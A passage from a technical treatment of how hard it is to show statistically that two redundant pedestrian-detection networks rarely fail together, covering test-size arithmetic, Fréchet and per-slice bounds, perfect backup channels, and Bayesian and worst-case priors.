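Pooled estimates usually have smaller errors on average across slices, but a safety engineer may care most about the slice that is unlike the others. Suppose the second slice in the table contains half-hidden pedestrians in night-time rain, and its true joint failure rate is 3%. Pooling reduces the estimate from 2.0% to 0.67%, because the model treats the slice as an ordinary one that had more failures by chance. Pooling towards similar slices is safer, for example with a regression that estimates separate effects for night, rain and occlusion. But the regression would still underestimate the rate if the combination of these conditions were much worse than their separate effects suggest. For a slice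 where a joint failure could injure someone, the upper limit from its own data is safer to report, even though it is much higher.

### Slices found by searching the results

Engineers often look for slices with high joint failure rates after a test, either by hand or with software that tries many combinations of properties. This is a good way to find faults, but it tends to overestimate the failure rate of the worst slices. Suppose a program examines 200 slices of 500 images each, and every slice has a true joint failure rate of 0.4%. Each slice will have 2 joint failures on average. If the slices do not overlap, the worst one will typically have about 7 by chance alone, a rate of 1.4%.

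An error in that direction mainly wastes effort, but the opposite error is more dangerous. About 27 of the 200 slices would have no joint failures, and a developer who restricted the car to those conditions could report zero joint failures in testing even though the true rate had not improved. The same problem arises if the developer keeps redrawing the slices until the networks appear independent within them.

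As with choosing the best of many pairs, the remedy is to search for slices in one set of data and measure co-failure on another. The second set should come from different drives, since a slice such as "wet cobblestones at dusk" may appear in the first set only because one car spent an evening on one street.

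## Why joint failures on rare hazardous inputs are almost never observed

Every estimate so far requires some joint failures to count. A pair of networks good enough for a safety-critical system would produce almost none in a test of practical size. Measuring the correlation between the networks' errors takes about as much data as counting joint failures. And even when the average joint failure rate is low, both networks can still fail often on a small class of inputs.

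### Thirty million demands

Safety requirements are strict because exposure is large. Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a system exactly at this limit would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Nuclear requirements limit failures per demand rather than per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, give a limit of one failure in ten million demands for the Sizewell B reactor's protection system and one in a billion for a newer British design.

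By the 3/N bound, showing a joint failure probability of one in ten million at 95% confidence takes about 30 million independent demands without a joint failure. The table gives the same calculation for other targets, and the chance that a pair exactly at the target would fail together at least once in a test of 10,000 demands:

| Target for p_AB | Failure-free demands needed | Chance of any joint failure in 10,000 demands |
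|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 0.001% |

A pair that just meets the target will probably fail the longer test, because it averages three joint failures during it. A pair needs a true joint failure rate of one tenth of the target to have a 74% chance of passing.

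The labels would also have to be almost perfect. If 1 label in 1,000 were wrong and both networks were right on those images, a test of 30 million images would record about 30,000 false joint failures. Reviewers would have to find the few real ones among them.

A car that crashes once in N hours on average has a 37% chance of completing N hours without a crash, so a test of that length cannot reliably distinguish it from a car that never crashes. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proves that the chance of a crash-free test of this length is at least 13.5% for rare events.

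### Test distances and frame counts

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving. They assume the public would want automated cars to be a thousand times safer, or one fatal accident per billion hours. At 30 miles per hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles, and the 3/N bound would raise the required distance to 90 billion miles. They add that a change to the planning software restarts the test, because a car that drives differently meets different situations. Developers can still test a new detector on old recordings.

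Gottschalk and colleagues made a similar estimate for Germany and converted it to camera frames. They started from the 4.0 road deaths per billion kilometres in 2019, or one per 250 million kilometres, then applied a series of factors:

| Assumption | Best case | Frames so far | Worst case | Frames so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance per death for human drivers | 250 million km | – | 2.5 billion km | – |
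| Distance between usable frames | 10 m | 25 billion | 1 m | 2.5 trillion |
| Factor for statistical confidence | 3 (95%) | 75 billion | 9.2 (99.99%) | 23 trillion |
| Safety compared with human drivers | 10 times | 750 billion | 100 times | 2,300 trillion |
| Share of the permitted risk for perception | 1/2 | 1.5 trillion | 1/10 | 23,000 trillion |

Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge that these values are rough guesses, except for the accident statistics and the confidence factor. The worst case uses a longer distance per death because one accident can kill several people, and many of those killed did not cause the accident. Counting injuries instead of deaths would reduce the number of frames by a factor of about 100.

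Even in the best case, labelling enough frames would be unaffordable. At five minutes per frame and the German minimum wage, labelling 1.5 trillion frames would cost about €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's gross domestic product that year. Gottschalk and colleagues considered labelling only the frames that matter for safety, but rejected this because some fatal accidents with driver-assistance systems began in situations that a person would have thought harmless.

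Redundancy seems to offer a way out. In the best case, the system may have one fatal perception failure in 5 billion kilometres. If two channels fail independently, each may fail about once in 71,000 kilometres, since the square of that rate gives the target. Testing each channel separately then takes only about 260,000 kilometres. With φ = 0.01, the formula p_AB ≈ φp + p² allows each channel only one failure in 50 million kilometres:

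| Test | Permitted failures per channel | Labelled frames |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system, directly | – | 1.5 trillion |
| Each channel, φ = 0.01 | 1 in 50 million km | 37 billion |
| Each channel, independent | 1 in 71,000 km | 52 million |

A correlation that most people would call negligible thus raises the number of frames about 700-fold. Both lower rows assume that φ is already known, so they leave out the work of measuring it.

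The figure of 52 million also depends on what counts as one trial. Gottschalk and colleagues treat each kilometre as a trial, so the channels fail together if both fail anywhere in the same kilometre. The same calculation would give 5 million frames if each trial were a single frame, and 520 million if each were a drive of 100 kilometres. The direct test takes 1.5 trillion frames in all three cases. Shorter trials seem to need fewer frames because they require a stronger assumption, namely that a failure of one channel is unrelated to a failure of the other a moment later.

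### The cost of proving low correlation

An engineer who wants to use the 52 million figure has to show that the channels are close to independent, meaning that φ is no larger than each channel's failure rate p. The earlier formula from Gottschalk and colleagues puts this at about z²/p² trials, where z is the normal quantile for the chosen confidence level. Let p_tol be the highest system failure probability that the engineer can tolerate. Two independent channels just meet that target if p = √p_tol, so the formula becomes

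N ≈ z²/p_tol

At 95% confidence, Gottschalk and colleagues use z² = 2.7, while a direct test of the system needs 3/p_tol. Proving that the correlation is low therefore takes nearly as much data as testing the whole system. For the German example, proving low correlation takes about 1.35 trillion frames.

This formula treats the estimated correlation as normally distributed, which is doubtful when joint failures are rare. With a target of one in ten million, each channel may fail about once in 3,160 demands, and the formula requires 27 million demands. Each channel would then fail about 8,500 times, but independent channels would fail together only 2.7 times on average. One joint failure more or less changes the estimate of φ by 0.00012, over a third of the 0.00032 that the engineer is trying to rule out, so the estimate moves in steps too large to follow a smooth bell curve.

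The counts can also be used directly, without the formula. If φ is at most p, the joint failure probability is at most about two in ten million. With 27 million demands, the upper confidence limit falls below that value only if the channels fail together at most once. Independent channels would pass this test about 25% of the time. Raising that chance to 79% takes 100 million demands. The formula of Gottschalk and colleagues therefore gives the right order of magnitude, but its figure is, if anything, too low.

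The many single failures give a precise estimate of each channel's own failure rate, but only the number of joint failures shows whether the channels are dependent.

### Older limits on testing software

Software engineers reached the same conclusion about ordinary programs in the early 1990s. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for the first failure is about 114,000 years with ten copies on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

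They then asked whether running several versions of a program would make the proof easier. For three versions with a majority vote, the system's failure probability is

P_sys = P₁₂ + P₁₃ + P₂₃ − 2P₁₂₃

where P₁₂ is the probability that versions 1 and 2 both fail, and so on. P_sys can never be smaller than any of the pairwise terms, so if the system has to meet a limit of one in a billion, every pair has to meet it too. Under independence, P₁₂ is the product of two failure rates that are large enough to measure. Without independence, engineers have to measure P₁₂ itself, and this is as hard as measuring P_sys.

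Butler and Finelli give an example of how a long test can mislead. Suppose each version in a three-version system fails once in 100,000 hours, and any two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. In 100 years of testing, each version would fail about nine times, and a given pair would have a 92% chance of never failing together. An engineer who took nine failures of each version, with none in common, as strong evidence of independence would calculate a system failure rate hundreds of times too low.

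In this example, version 2 has a 1% chance of failing when version 1 fails, so version 1 would have to fail about 100 times, over more than 1,000 years, before a single joint failure became likely. Experiments such as Knight and Leveson's revealed dependence only because the programs failed often. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove independence but can never establish it for very reliable programs.

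They also reject predicting joint failures from quantities that are easier to measure. This requires a formula linking those quantities to joint failures, and data can confirm the formula only for programs unreliable enough to fail during a test. The same objection applies to measuring beta on common errors and multiplying it by a tiny failure rate.

In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar limit with Bayesian statistics. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and sees it run for t hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failure is only one half. The observer must therefore see the program run for a billion hours without failure before giving it an even chance of surviving another billion. To give it an even chance of surviving a million hours after a test of only 1,000, the observer must believe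 the million-hour figure almost fully before the test begins.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software, but states that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### A dangerous class that the test never contains

A small p_AB is hard to measure, but even a test that measures it well can miss the failures that matter most, because p_AB is an average over all inputs.

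Suppose that 1 input in 100,000 shows a person lying in the road, and that both channels miss the person in half of these inputs. A test set of 10,000 random images contains no such image with probability

(1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

The class adds 0.000005 to the joint failure probability, which is 50 times the target of one in ten million. In a fleet that meets a million pedestrians a day, it would cause about five joint misses every day. But for the pair in the example table, it would raise p_AB only from 0.4000% to 0.4005%, and the conditional co-failure probability from 0.4000 to 0.4003. The interval for the conditional probability runs from 0.30 to 0.50, which is too wide to show a change that small, so the measured beta would be effectively the same with or without the class.

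If the test happened to include one of these images and both channels missed the person, the number of joint errors would rise from 40 to 41. Nobody would notice the increase, since the count varies by about six from one test to another, though an engineer who looked at all 41 images might notice the missed person.

As the networks improve on ordinary inputs, people lying in the road account for a larger share of joint failures, but those failures are no easier to find by testing. Suppose new versions of the two networks fail together on only one in ten million ordinary inputs. People lying in the road would then account for 98% of all joint failures, but a test of 10,000 images would still have a 95% chance of containing no joint failure.

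Much larger random tests would find the class:

| Aim | Random images needed |
|---|---|
| 95% chance that the class appears at all | 300,000 |
| 95% chance of at least one joint failure on it | 600,000 |
| About 100 examples, enough to estimate its joint failure rate to within 10 percentage points | 10 million |

A joint failure rate also gives every failure the same weight. The 40 joint errors in the example might all involve distant pedestrians whom the car would detect a second later, with plenty of time to stop. The car would not have that time if the networks missed a person lying a short distance ahead.

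There may also be many rare classes. With 100 of them, each as common and as difficult as the one above, a test of 10,000 images would contain about ten images from these classes, each from a different one. If the developer retrained both networks until they handled all ten of those classes, the other 90 or so would remain as dangerous as before. Ordinary software shows a similar pattern. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation. Testing finds the common faults first, so each further improvement takes longer.

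### Evidence other than random tests

The strongest reply is that a safety claim need not rest on random testing alone. People who make this reply can accept all the arithmetic above, but they reject the premise that the tester knows nothing about the system except whether it failed on each randomly drawn demand. In Littlewood and Strigini's Bayesian version, this premise is the assumption that the observer starts with no opinion.

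A tester who suspects that people lying in the road (the hidden class) are a problem can put a dummy on a test track. If both channels miss it together half the time, five independent trials have a 97% chance of revealing a joint failure. A random test needs 600,000 images for a similar chance. However, the tester has to think of the class first, and five trials do not measure how often people lie in the road.

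Littlewood and Strigini agree with part of the reply. In their 2011 article, they say that readers often credit them with a fixed limit on what engineers can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They never proposed one, and what engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence. Fast computers also allow far longer simulated tests than were possible in 1993, though it is then harder to be sure that the simulation is realistic and that the program checking the answers is correct. Littlewood and Strigini also recommend collecting evidence that a program contains no faults at all. Such evidence may be obtainable for a small, simple backup channel, but not for a network that has already made 100 errors in a test.

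Mathematical proof is another source of evidence. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that life-critical systems require formal methods, and that engineers must design the systems so that these methods are practical. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof covers only a formal description of the system and its surroundings. Nobody has a complete formal description of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

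Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues combine formal planning rules with redundant sensing, and claim that this approach can reach one fatality per billion hours with only about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. This is close to what the 3/N bound gives for two independent sensing systems, each of which may fail about once in 32,000 hours. If φ were 0.01, however, each system could fail only about once in 10 million hours, which would take 30 million hours to show. Their approach avoids a billion-hour test by assuming independence, but testing that assumption would take about as long.

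The driving-safety standard ISO 21448 allows a similar reduction in testing. Betschinske and colleagues report that developers may set a separate, easier test target for each redundant channel, but only if they can rule out shared failure modes or account for them in the statistical model. They assessed ten ways of reducing road testing, including this one, and found that none could fully replace it.

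Other evidence also has to be strong to make much difference. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has produced a sufficiently reliable system all n times it was used. For an observer with no prior opinion, the probability that the method will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance that the next system will miss its target. A long failure-free test adds confidence, but in their view not enough to reach the strictest targets.

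Engineers can also avoid needing such a low failure probability. British nuclear guidance at the time of the 1993 paper did not let anyone assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software, so designers had to add separate safety systems. Thirty thousand failure-free demands are enough to support that figure for the software, but the combined system meets a stricter target only if the added systems do not fail on the same demands.

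## Conservative bounds on the joint failure probability

Engineers can put an upper bound on a joint failure probability even when it is too small to measure. The simplest bounds use only each channel's own failure rate. Tighter bounds also need a limit on dependence, a backup channel that may be perfect, or an assessor's prior beliefs, and they are only as reliable as the evidence supporting these additions.

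### The smaller failure rate

Both channels can fail only on a demand where A fails, so p_AB is at most p_A. The same is true of B, which gives the upper Fréchet bound:

p_AB ≤ min(p_A, p_B)

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) make the same point in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems* when they say that a 1oo2 system is at least as reliable as its better channel. If two networks each fail on 1% of demands, they fail together on at most 1% of demands, and two copies of the same network reach this bound.

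If both channels were tested on the same data, counting their joint failures gives an upper limit on p_AB at least as low as the Fréchet bound. The Fréchet bound is more useful when one channel has a much longer test record than the pair. Suppose a radar channel missed 100 of a million pedestrians, which gives a 95% upper limit of 0.012% for its failure rate. If the radar and a camera network have had only 10,000 joint tests, with no joint failure, the 3/N bound is 0.03%. The radar's own record gives the lower of the two upper limits on p_AB, provided its test had the right operational profile.

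For a 2oo3 system, every system failure involves at least two channel failures, so the system's failure rate is at most (p_A + p_B + p_C)/2. If each channel has a failure rate of 1%, this bound is 1.5%. Without an assumption about dependence, the engineer therefore cannot rule out that the voted system fails more often than a single channel.

### The smaller rate in each slice

The bound also holds within each slice of the operational profile. Adding up the slices, weighted by their shares of demands w_s, gives

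p_AB ≤ Σ w_s min(p_A,s, p_B,s)

This is much lower than the overall bound when the channels have different weaknesses. Take two slices that each contain half of the demands:

| Slice | A's failure rate | B's failure rate | Smaller rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Second | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.001 |
| All demands | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The overall bound is 0.01 and the per-slice bound is 0.001. The smaller rate is the same in both slices, so the bound of 0.001 would also hold for a fleet with a different mix of slices. In general, if the mix is unknown, the engineer can use the highest slice bound.

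Slicing does not tighten the bound when each slice is equally hard for both channels. In the earlier day and night example, the two detectors each miss 0.5% of pedestrians by day and 5.5% at night, so the per-slice bound is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%, the same as without slices.

Dividing slices further never raises the true value of the bound. If every slice held a single input, the bound would equal p_AB, because each network is either right or wrong on that input. In practice, smaller slices contain fewer test images, so the estimated failure rates are less certain. Suppose each slice above has 5,000 test images and the better channel fails on 5 of them. The upper limit on its failure rate is then 0.23% at 97.5% confidence. Using 97.5% for each slice ensures that both limits hold together with 95% confidence. The bound on p_AB then rises from 0.1% to 0.23%. The engineer also has to decide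 before the test which channel's rate to use in each slice, because picking the lower result afterwards makes the limit too optimistic.

### Assumed limits on dependence

To get below the Fréchet bound without counting joint failures, an engineer has to assume something about how the failures overlap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do this with a ratio. They call two channels one-sided c-approximately independent if

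p_AB ≤ c × p_A × p_B

With c = 1, the condition requires that the channels fail together no more often than independent channels would. It sets no lower limit, so channels with opposite weaknesses also satisfy it. If all three pairs in a 2oo3 system meet the condition and every channel has the same p, the system's failure rate is at most 3cp².

In the example table, the observed ratio p_AB/(p_A p_B) is 0.004/(0.01 × 0.01) = 40. The highest possible ratio for channels with equal p is 1/p, which is 100 here. This maximum rises as channels improve, so a value of c measured on common errors does not apply to rare ones. For example, if B fails on 1% of the demands on which A fails, the ratio is 1 for channels that each fail on 1% of demands, but 1,000 for channels that each fail on one demand in 100,000.

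The table shows how much testing an assumed c would save if the target for p_AB is one in ten million:

| Assumed c | Permitted failure rate of each channel | Failure-free demands per channel | Share of A's failures on which B may also fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3,162 | 9,500 | 0.03% |
| 40 | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1% |

A direct test takes 30 million demands, so even a limit of c = 1,000 would reduce the testing a hundredfold. But that limit requires B to work on at least 99% of the demands on which A fails, and in the example table B works on only 60% of them.

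As with φ, justifying a value of c with a joint test takes about as much data as testing the system directly. If N demands produce no joint failure, the 3/N bound gives c ≤ 3/(Np²). For channels that fail once in 20,000 demands, showing that c is at most 40 therefore takes 30 million demands without a joint failure.

Estimating c from slices takes less effort but can understate it. Assuming independence within each slice would give the day and night detectors a c of only 3.25, although their observed ratio is 40.

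Engineers can also argue from physics that darkness blinds a camera but not a radar. This is a good reason to expect less overlap between their failures, but it doesn't supply a number or cover a pedestrian hidden behind a van. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report that, for ordinary software, research had found no simple way to set an upper bound on the correlation between two channels' failures.

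A small c also does not guarantee that the second channel helps within a class of hazardous inputs. Suppose both channels miss the same half of the people lying in the road. Within that class, p_A, p_B and p_AB are all 0.5, so the ratio is only 2, although the second channel detects no one the first misses. An engineer who claims a small c for a hazard should also give the conditional co-failure probability, which is 1 in this case.

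### A backup channel that may be perfect

If one channel may be perfect, the joint failure probability can be bounded without assuming anything about how failures overlap. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider a 1oo2 system in which channel A is complex and will sometimes fail, while channel B is simple enough that it may never fail in a way that matters for safety. The idea was prompted by the Sizewell B reactor, whose main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The backup system is hard-wired and much simpler.

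Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and π_B the probability that B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby show that

p_AB ≤ p_A × π_B

With p_A = 0.001 and π_B = 0.01, the system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000. The proof has three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, and a perfect B never fails. Every system failure therefore requires that A fails and B is imperfect.
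2. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails on every demand that defeats A. The probability of system failure is then the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Whether A fails depends on which demand arrives. Whether B is imperfect depends on how its developers built it, and is the same for every demand. Once p_A and π_B are known, neither event changes the probability of the other, so the two probabilities multiply.

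The third step works here because B's imperfection is a property of the whole channel. It would not work for the failures of two ordinary channels, because a difficult demand makes both more likely to fail. The second step already allows for the greatest possible overlap between failures.

A program is either perfect or imperfect, so Littlewood and Rushby interpret the probability π_B as the share of imperfect programs among all those that the same development process might have produced for the same problem. Evidence for a low π_B includes a formal specification, a mathematical proof that the program meets it, and tests without a failure. A single failure shows that the program is imperfect, and the developers then have to replace the whole channel.

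Assessors do not know p_A and π_B exactly, and a doubt about one can spread to the other. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood the requirements, B's developers may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a probability C that a shared fault makes the whole system certain to fail. The bound is then approximately

C + P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's mean estimates of p_A and π_B. They consider a C of one in ten million plausible for a system whose channels share very little, but suggest 1 in 100,000 to be safe, in line with the limits British regulators place on such claims. In the example, this doubles the bound to 2 in 100,000. No improvement to either channel could then take it below 1 in 100,000.

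A neural network is a poor candidate for B, because the example networks have already failed in testing and nobody has a complete formal description of a pedestrian that could be used to prove a better network correct. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, likewise see no prospect of fault-free software for automated vehicles, because the software relies on imperfect machine learning to perform a complex task.

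A network could serve as A, with a simple B that stops the car whenever a range sensor detects something close ahead. The claim of perfection would have to cover the sensor too. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 accident involving an Airbus A330 that had a poor algorithm for removing spikes from sensor data and no diverse backup for it. B would also have to stop the car for everyone A might miss, which would probably make it brake often for no reason. Littlewood and Rushby analyse such unnecessary activations separately, since a 1oo2 system can make them more frequent.

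### Quasi-perfect channels

Tests cannot distinguish a perfect program from one that fails once in a trillion demands. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, therefore replace perfection with quasi-perfection, which means a failure probability of at most some tiny ε. If π_B is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, then

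p_AB ≤ ε(1 − π_B) + p_A × π_B

The first term covers the case where B is quasi-perfect, since the two channels cannot fail together more often than B fails. The second term is the same as before. If ε is 1 in 10 million, the earlier bound of 1 in 100,000 rises by only 1%.

The choice of ε depends on how many demands the system will meet. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a reactor protection channel with about two demands a year for 50 years. An ε of 1 in 10,000 gives the channel a 99% chance of never failing. A fleet that meets a million pedestrians a day for ten years would need an ε of about 3 in a trillion for the same chance.

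Unlike confidence in perfection, confidence in quasi-perfection can grow with testing. In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues had found that in the worst case, confidence in perfection does not rise even after an unlimited number of successful tests. The table gives their upper bounds on π_B for two initial probabilities of perfection, with ε at one in a million:

| Failure-free tests | Initial probability of perfection 22% | Initial probability of perfection 90% |
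|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 4.7% |
| 100,000 | 74% | 2.5% |
| 10 million | 0.014% | 0.00013% |

The 22% comes loosely from Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which 6 of the 27 programs never failed. With 22% as the starting point, 100,000 tests hardly help.

The method still requires a nonzero prior probability that the program is truly perfect. Without it, the worst case is a program whose failure probability is just above ε, and no test can distinguish it from one just below ε. A network could be quasi-perfect, but failure-free tests alone would provide little evidence of it.

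Even with a suitable B, the result depends heavily on how the assessor states any doubts. Suppose ε is 1 in 10 million, and the assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 100,000 and 95% confident that π_B is below 0.01. Zhao and colleagues show that, however the two doubts are related, the assessor can be at least 90% confident that the system's failure probability is below 2 in 10 million. But the mean of that probability could be as high as 5%, because in the worst case the two 5% doubts coincide, with A then certain to fail and B certain not to be quasi-perfect. If the assessor is also sure that p_A is below 0.001 and π_B is below 0.1, the bound on the mean falls to about 5 in a million.

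### Bayesian estimates and their priors

If neither channel could plausibly be perfect, an assessor can add other evidence through a Bayesian prior, a probability distribution for p_AB representing beliefs before the test. The assessor then updates the prior with the test results to get a posterior distribution. The usual choice for a joint test is the Dirichlet prior described earlier, which has the same effect as adding imaginary results to the real ones.

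A formula from Troffaes and colleagues shows how the prior affects the estimate. Suppose the prior is worth s imaginary demands, of which a fraction t are joint failures. After n joint failures in N real demands, the posterior mean is

(n + st)/(N + s)

The uniform prior has one imaginary demand per cell, so s = 4 and st = 1. If 10,000 real demands produce no joint failure, the mean is 1/10,004. The 1 in the numerator is the imaginary joint failure, so the estimate of about 1 in 10,000 comes from the prior. Other priors give very different results from the same test:

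| Imaginary joint failures | Posterior mean | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5,200 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 3 million |

The first upper limit is the 3/N bound. The last is almost a thousand times lower, although the test was the same.

Littlewood and colleagues found another drawback of Dirichlet priors. With any such prior, the posterior distribution of p_AB depends only on the numbers of joint failures and demands. It is the same whether each channel failed 100 times alone or not at all, so recording the channels separately does not help the assessor estimate p_AB.

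Other priors can use that information. Littlewood and colleagues took two channels with known failure rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, and assumed that every value of p_AB up to the Fréchet bound of 0.0005 was equally likely. They then calculated how beliefs would change after 10,000 demands without a joint failure:

| Information used | 95% upper limit for p_AB |
|---|---|
| Prior only | 0.00048 |
| No joint failures | 0.00029 |
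| No joint failures, 10 failures of A alone and 5 of B alone | 0.00018 |
| No failures of either channel | 0.00049 |

The single failures in the third row lower the limit because strongly dependent channels would probably have failed together at least once. In the last row, a test without any failure makes the assessor slightly more pessimistic. The probability that neither channel fails is 1 − p_A − p_B + p_AB. For fixed p_A and p_B, this probability is highest when the channels' failures coincide, so a flawless test is evidence of dependence.

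Littlewood and colleagues conclude that this prior is useful only if the test is long enough to produce some single failures. Tests of neural networks usually meet this condition easily, but the prior still lowers the limit by only about 40%.

### The worst prior that fits the stated beliefs

Few assessors can defend a complete prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few stated beliefs and uses the prior that gives the least confidence in the claim among all those that fit these beliefs. Salako and Zhao credit the idea to Bishop and colleagues (2011). The method treats the system as a single unit, so for a redundant pair it counts only joint failures and ignores failures of just one network.

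Suppose an assessor has confidence θ, before the test, that p_AB is at most a demanding goal ε. After N independent demands without a joint failure, the assessor wants to know how confident to be that p_AB is at most a less demanding limit b. The worst prior follows in three steps:

1. A pair with joint failure probability x passes the test with probability (1 − x)^N, so a smaller x makes a pass more likely.
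2. Among the values that meet the goal, ε itself is the least likely to pass. The worst prior puts all of θ there.
3. Among the values that violate the limit, those just above b are the most likely to pass. The worst prior puts the remaining 1 − θ there.

By Bayes' theorem, the confidence in the limit is then

θ(1 − ε)^N / [θ(1 − ε)^N + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^N]

The next table uses a goal of 1 in 100,000:

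| Confidence in the goal before the test | 95% upper limit for p_AB after 10,000 demands without a joint failure | Such demands needed for 95% confidence in a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.052% | 57,000 |
| 50% | 0.030% | 33,000 |
| 75% | 0.019% | 21,000 |
| 90% | 0.009% | 8,300 |

With a prior confidence of 50%, the results are close to the 3/N bound. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no testing. The method therefore reduces testing only for an assessor who already has good reason to trust the pair, and it requires them to state how much they trust it.

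Salako and Zhao use a prior confidence of 75% as an illustration. To justify that figure for two networks, a developer might need a record of similar pairs that met the same goal in use. A good result on common errors would not be enough, for the reasons given in the previous section.

### Doubts about independent tests

The formula above treats the demands as independent. The design effect corrects for clustering whose strength is known, but an assessor may be unsure whether there is any clustering. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to this case.

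A second unknown, λ, is the probability that a failure on one demand is followed by a failure on the next. Successive outcomes are independent if λ equals the failure probability, and failures cluster if λ is higher. The assessor states a probability that λ is higher, for example 5%.

The worst prior assigns this 5% to a pair whose joint failure probability is just above b and whose λ is 1. Such a pair either fails on every demand in the test or on none, so it passes with probability 1 − b, however long the test is. With a prior confidence of 75% in the goal of 1 in 100,000 and a limit of 1 in 10,000, the assessor's confidence in the limit changes as follows:

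| Demands without a joint failure | Confidence if demands are certainly independent | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 40,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |

With the doubt included, confidence never reaches 95%, and it eventually falls as the clean record grows. Even a pair that exactly meets the goal has only a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 independent demands without a joint failure, so a clean record that long begins to be evidence that something is wrong with the test. Salako and Zhao mention unusually easy demands and checking procedures that overlook failures as possible causes. Joint failures would be overlooked if the labels omitted the same pedestrians that both detectors missed.

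Confidence does not fall in this way if the system has some chance of being perfect. With a 75% prior probability of perfection and the same 5% doubt, confidence would level off at about 94%. This is another advantage of a simple backup channel over a pair of networks.

In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao also consider tests with failures and find, surprisingly, that a few isolated failures can eventually support more confidence than none. These failures are evidence against extreme clustering and show that the test can detect a failure. Each extra failure still greatly increases the testing required, and consecutive failures increase it more than isolated ones.

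Under the worst prior, a pair fails either always or never, which few assessors would believe. They still need a reason to exclude that prior, such as results from separate drives on different roads with independently checked labels. More frames from the same drives would not help.

### Robust priors for the alpha-factor model

An analyst can also calculate the result for a range of priors and report the lowest and highest values, instead of searching for the single worst prior. Troffaes and colleagues do this for the alpha-factor model, in which α_k is the share of failure events that involve exactly k channels. The analyst gives a range for the expected value of each α_k and for s, the number of imaginary events.

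They suggest choosing the range of s by asking the analyst two questions. The upper end is the number of single failures, with no multiple failures, that the analyst would need to see before halving the highest expected share of multiple failures. The lower end is the number of multiple failures, with no single failures, that the analyst would need to see before halving the lowest expected share of single failures. For the four-component system described earlier, they choose an upper end of 10 and a lower end of 1.

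None of that system's recorded failures involved all four components. With a prior expectation of 0.005 for α₄, the posterior expectation ranges from 0.00014 to 0.0011. If the analyst says only that the prior expectation is at most 0.005, the lower bound falls to zero. Fixing s at 2 would have given an upper bound of only 0.0002, and Troffaes and colleagues think the estimate should not fall that quickly in response to a count of zero.

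They also give an invented example with two power lines that supply the same customers. In 12 years there were 11 failure events, 3 of which affected both lines. In national statistics, the usual share of double failures is 10% to 20%. With s between 1 and 4, the expected beta factor is between 0.36 and 0.41, compared with 0.43 from the counting estimator. Combining this range with the range for each line's failure rate gives about 0.19 to 0.24 double failures a year.

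When a test produces many joint failures, the bounds on the joint failure probability are close together. When it produces none, the upper bound depends mostly on the range of priors the analyst chose. A robust prior shows this influence but does not remove it.

### The bounds compared on one test

Suppose detectors A and B each miss 10 of 10,000 pedestrians and never miss the same one. The pedestrians fall into two slices of 5,000, each of which accounts for half of the demands in use. A misses 9 in the first slice and 1 in the second, and B does the opposite. The methods above then give these upper bounds on p_AB:

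| Method | Information needed besides the test results | Upper bound | Kind of bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller failure rate | None | 0.17% | 95% limit |
| Smaller rate in each slice | Share of each slice in use | 0.11% | 95% limit |
| Direct count of joint failures | None | 0.03% | 95% limit |
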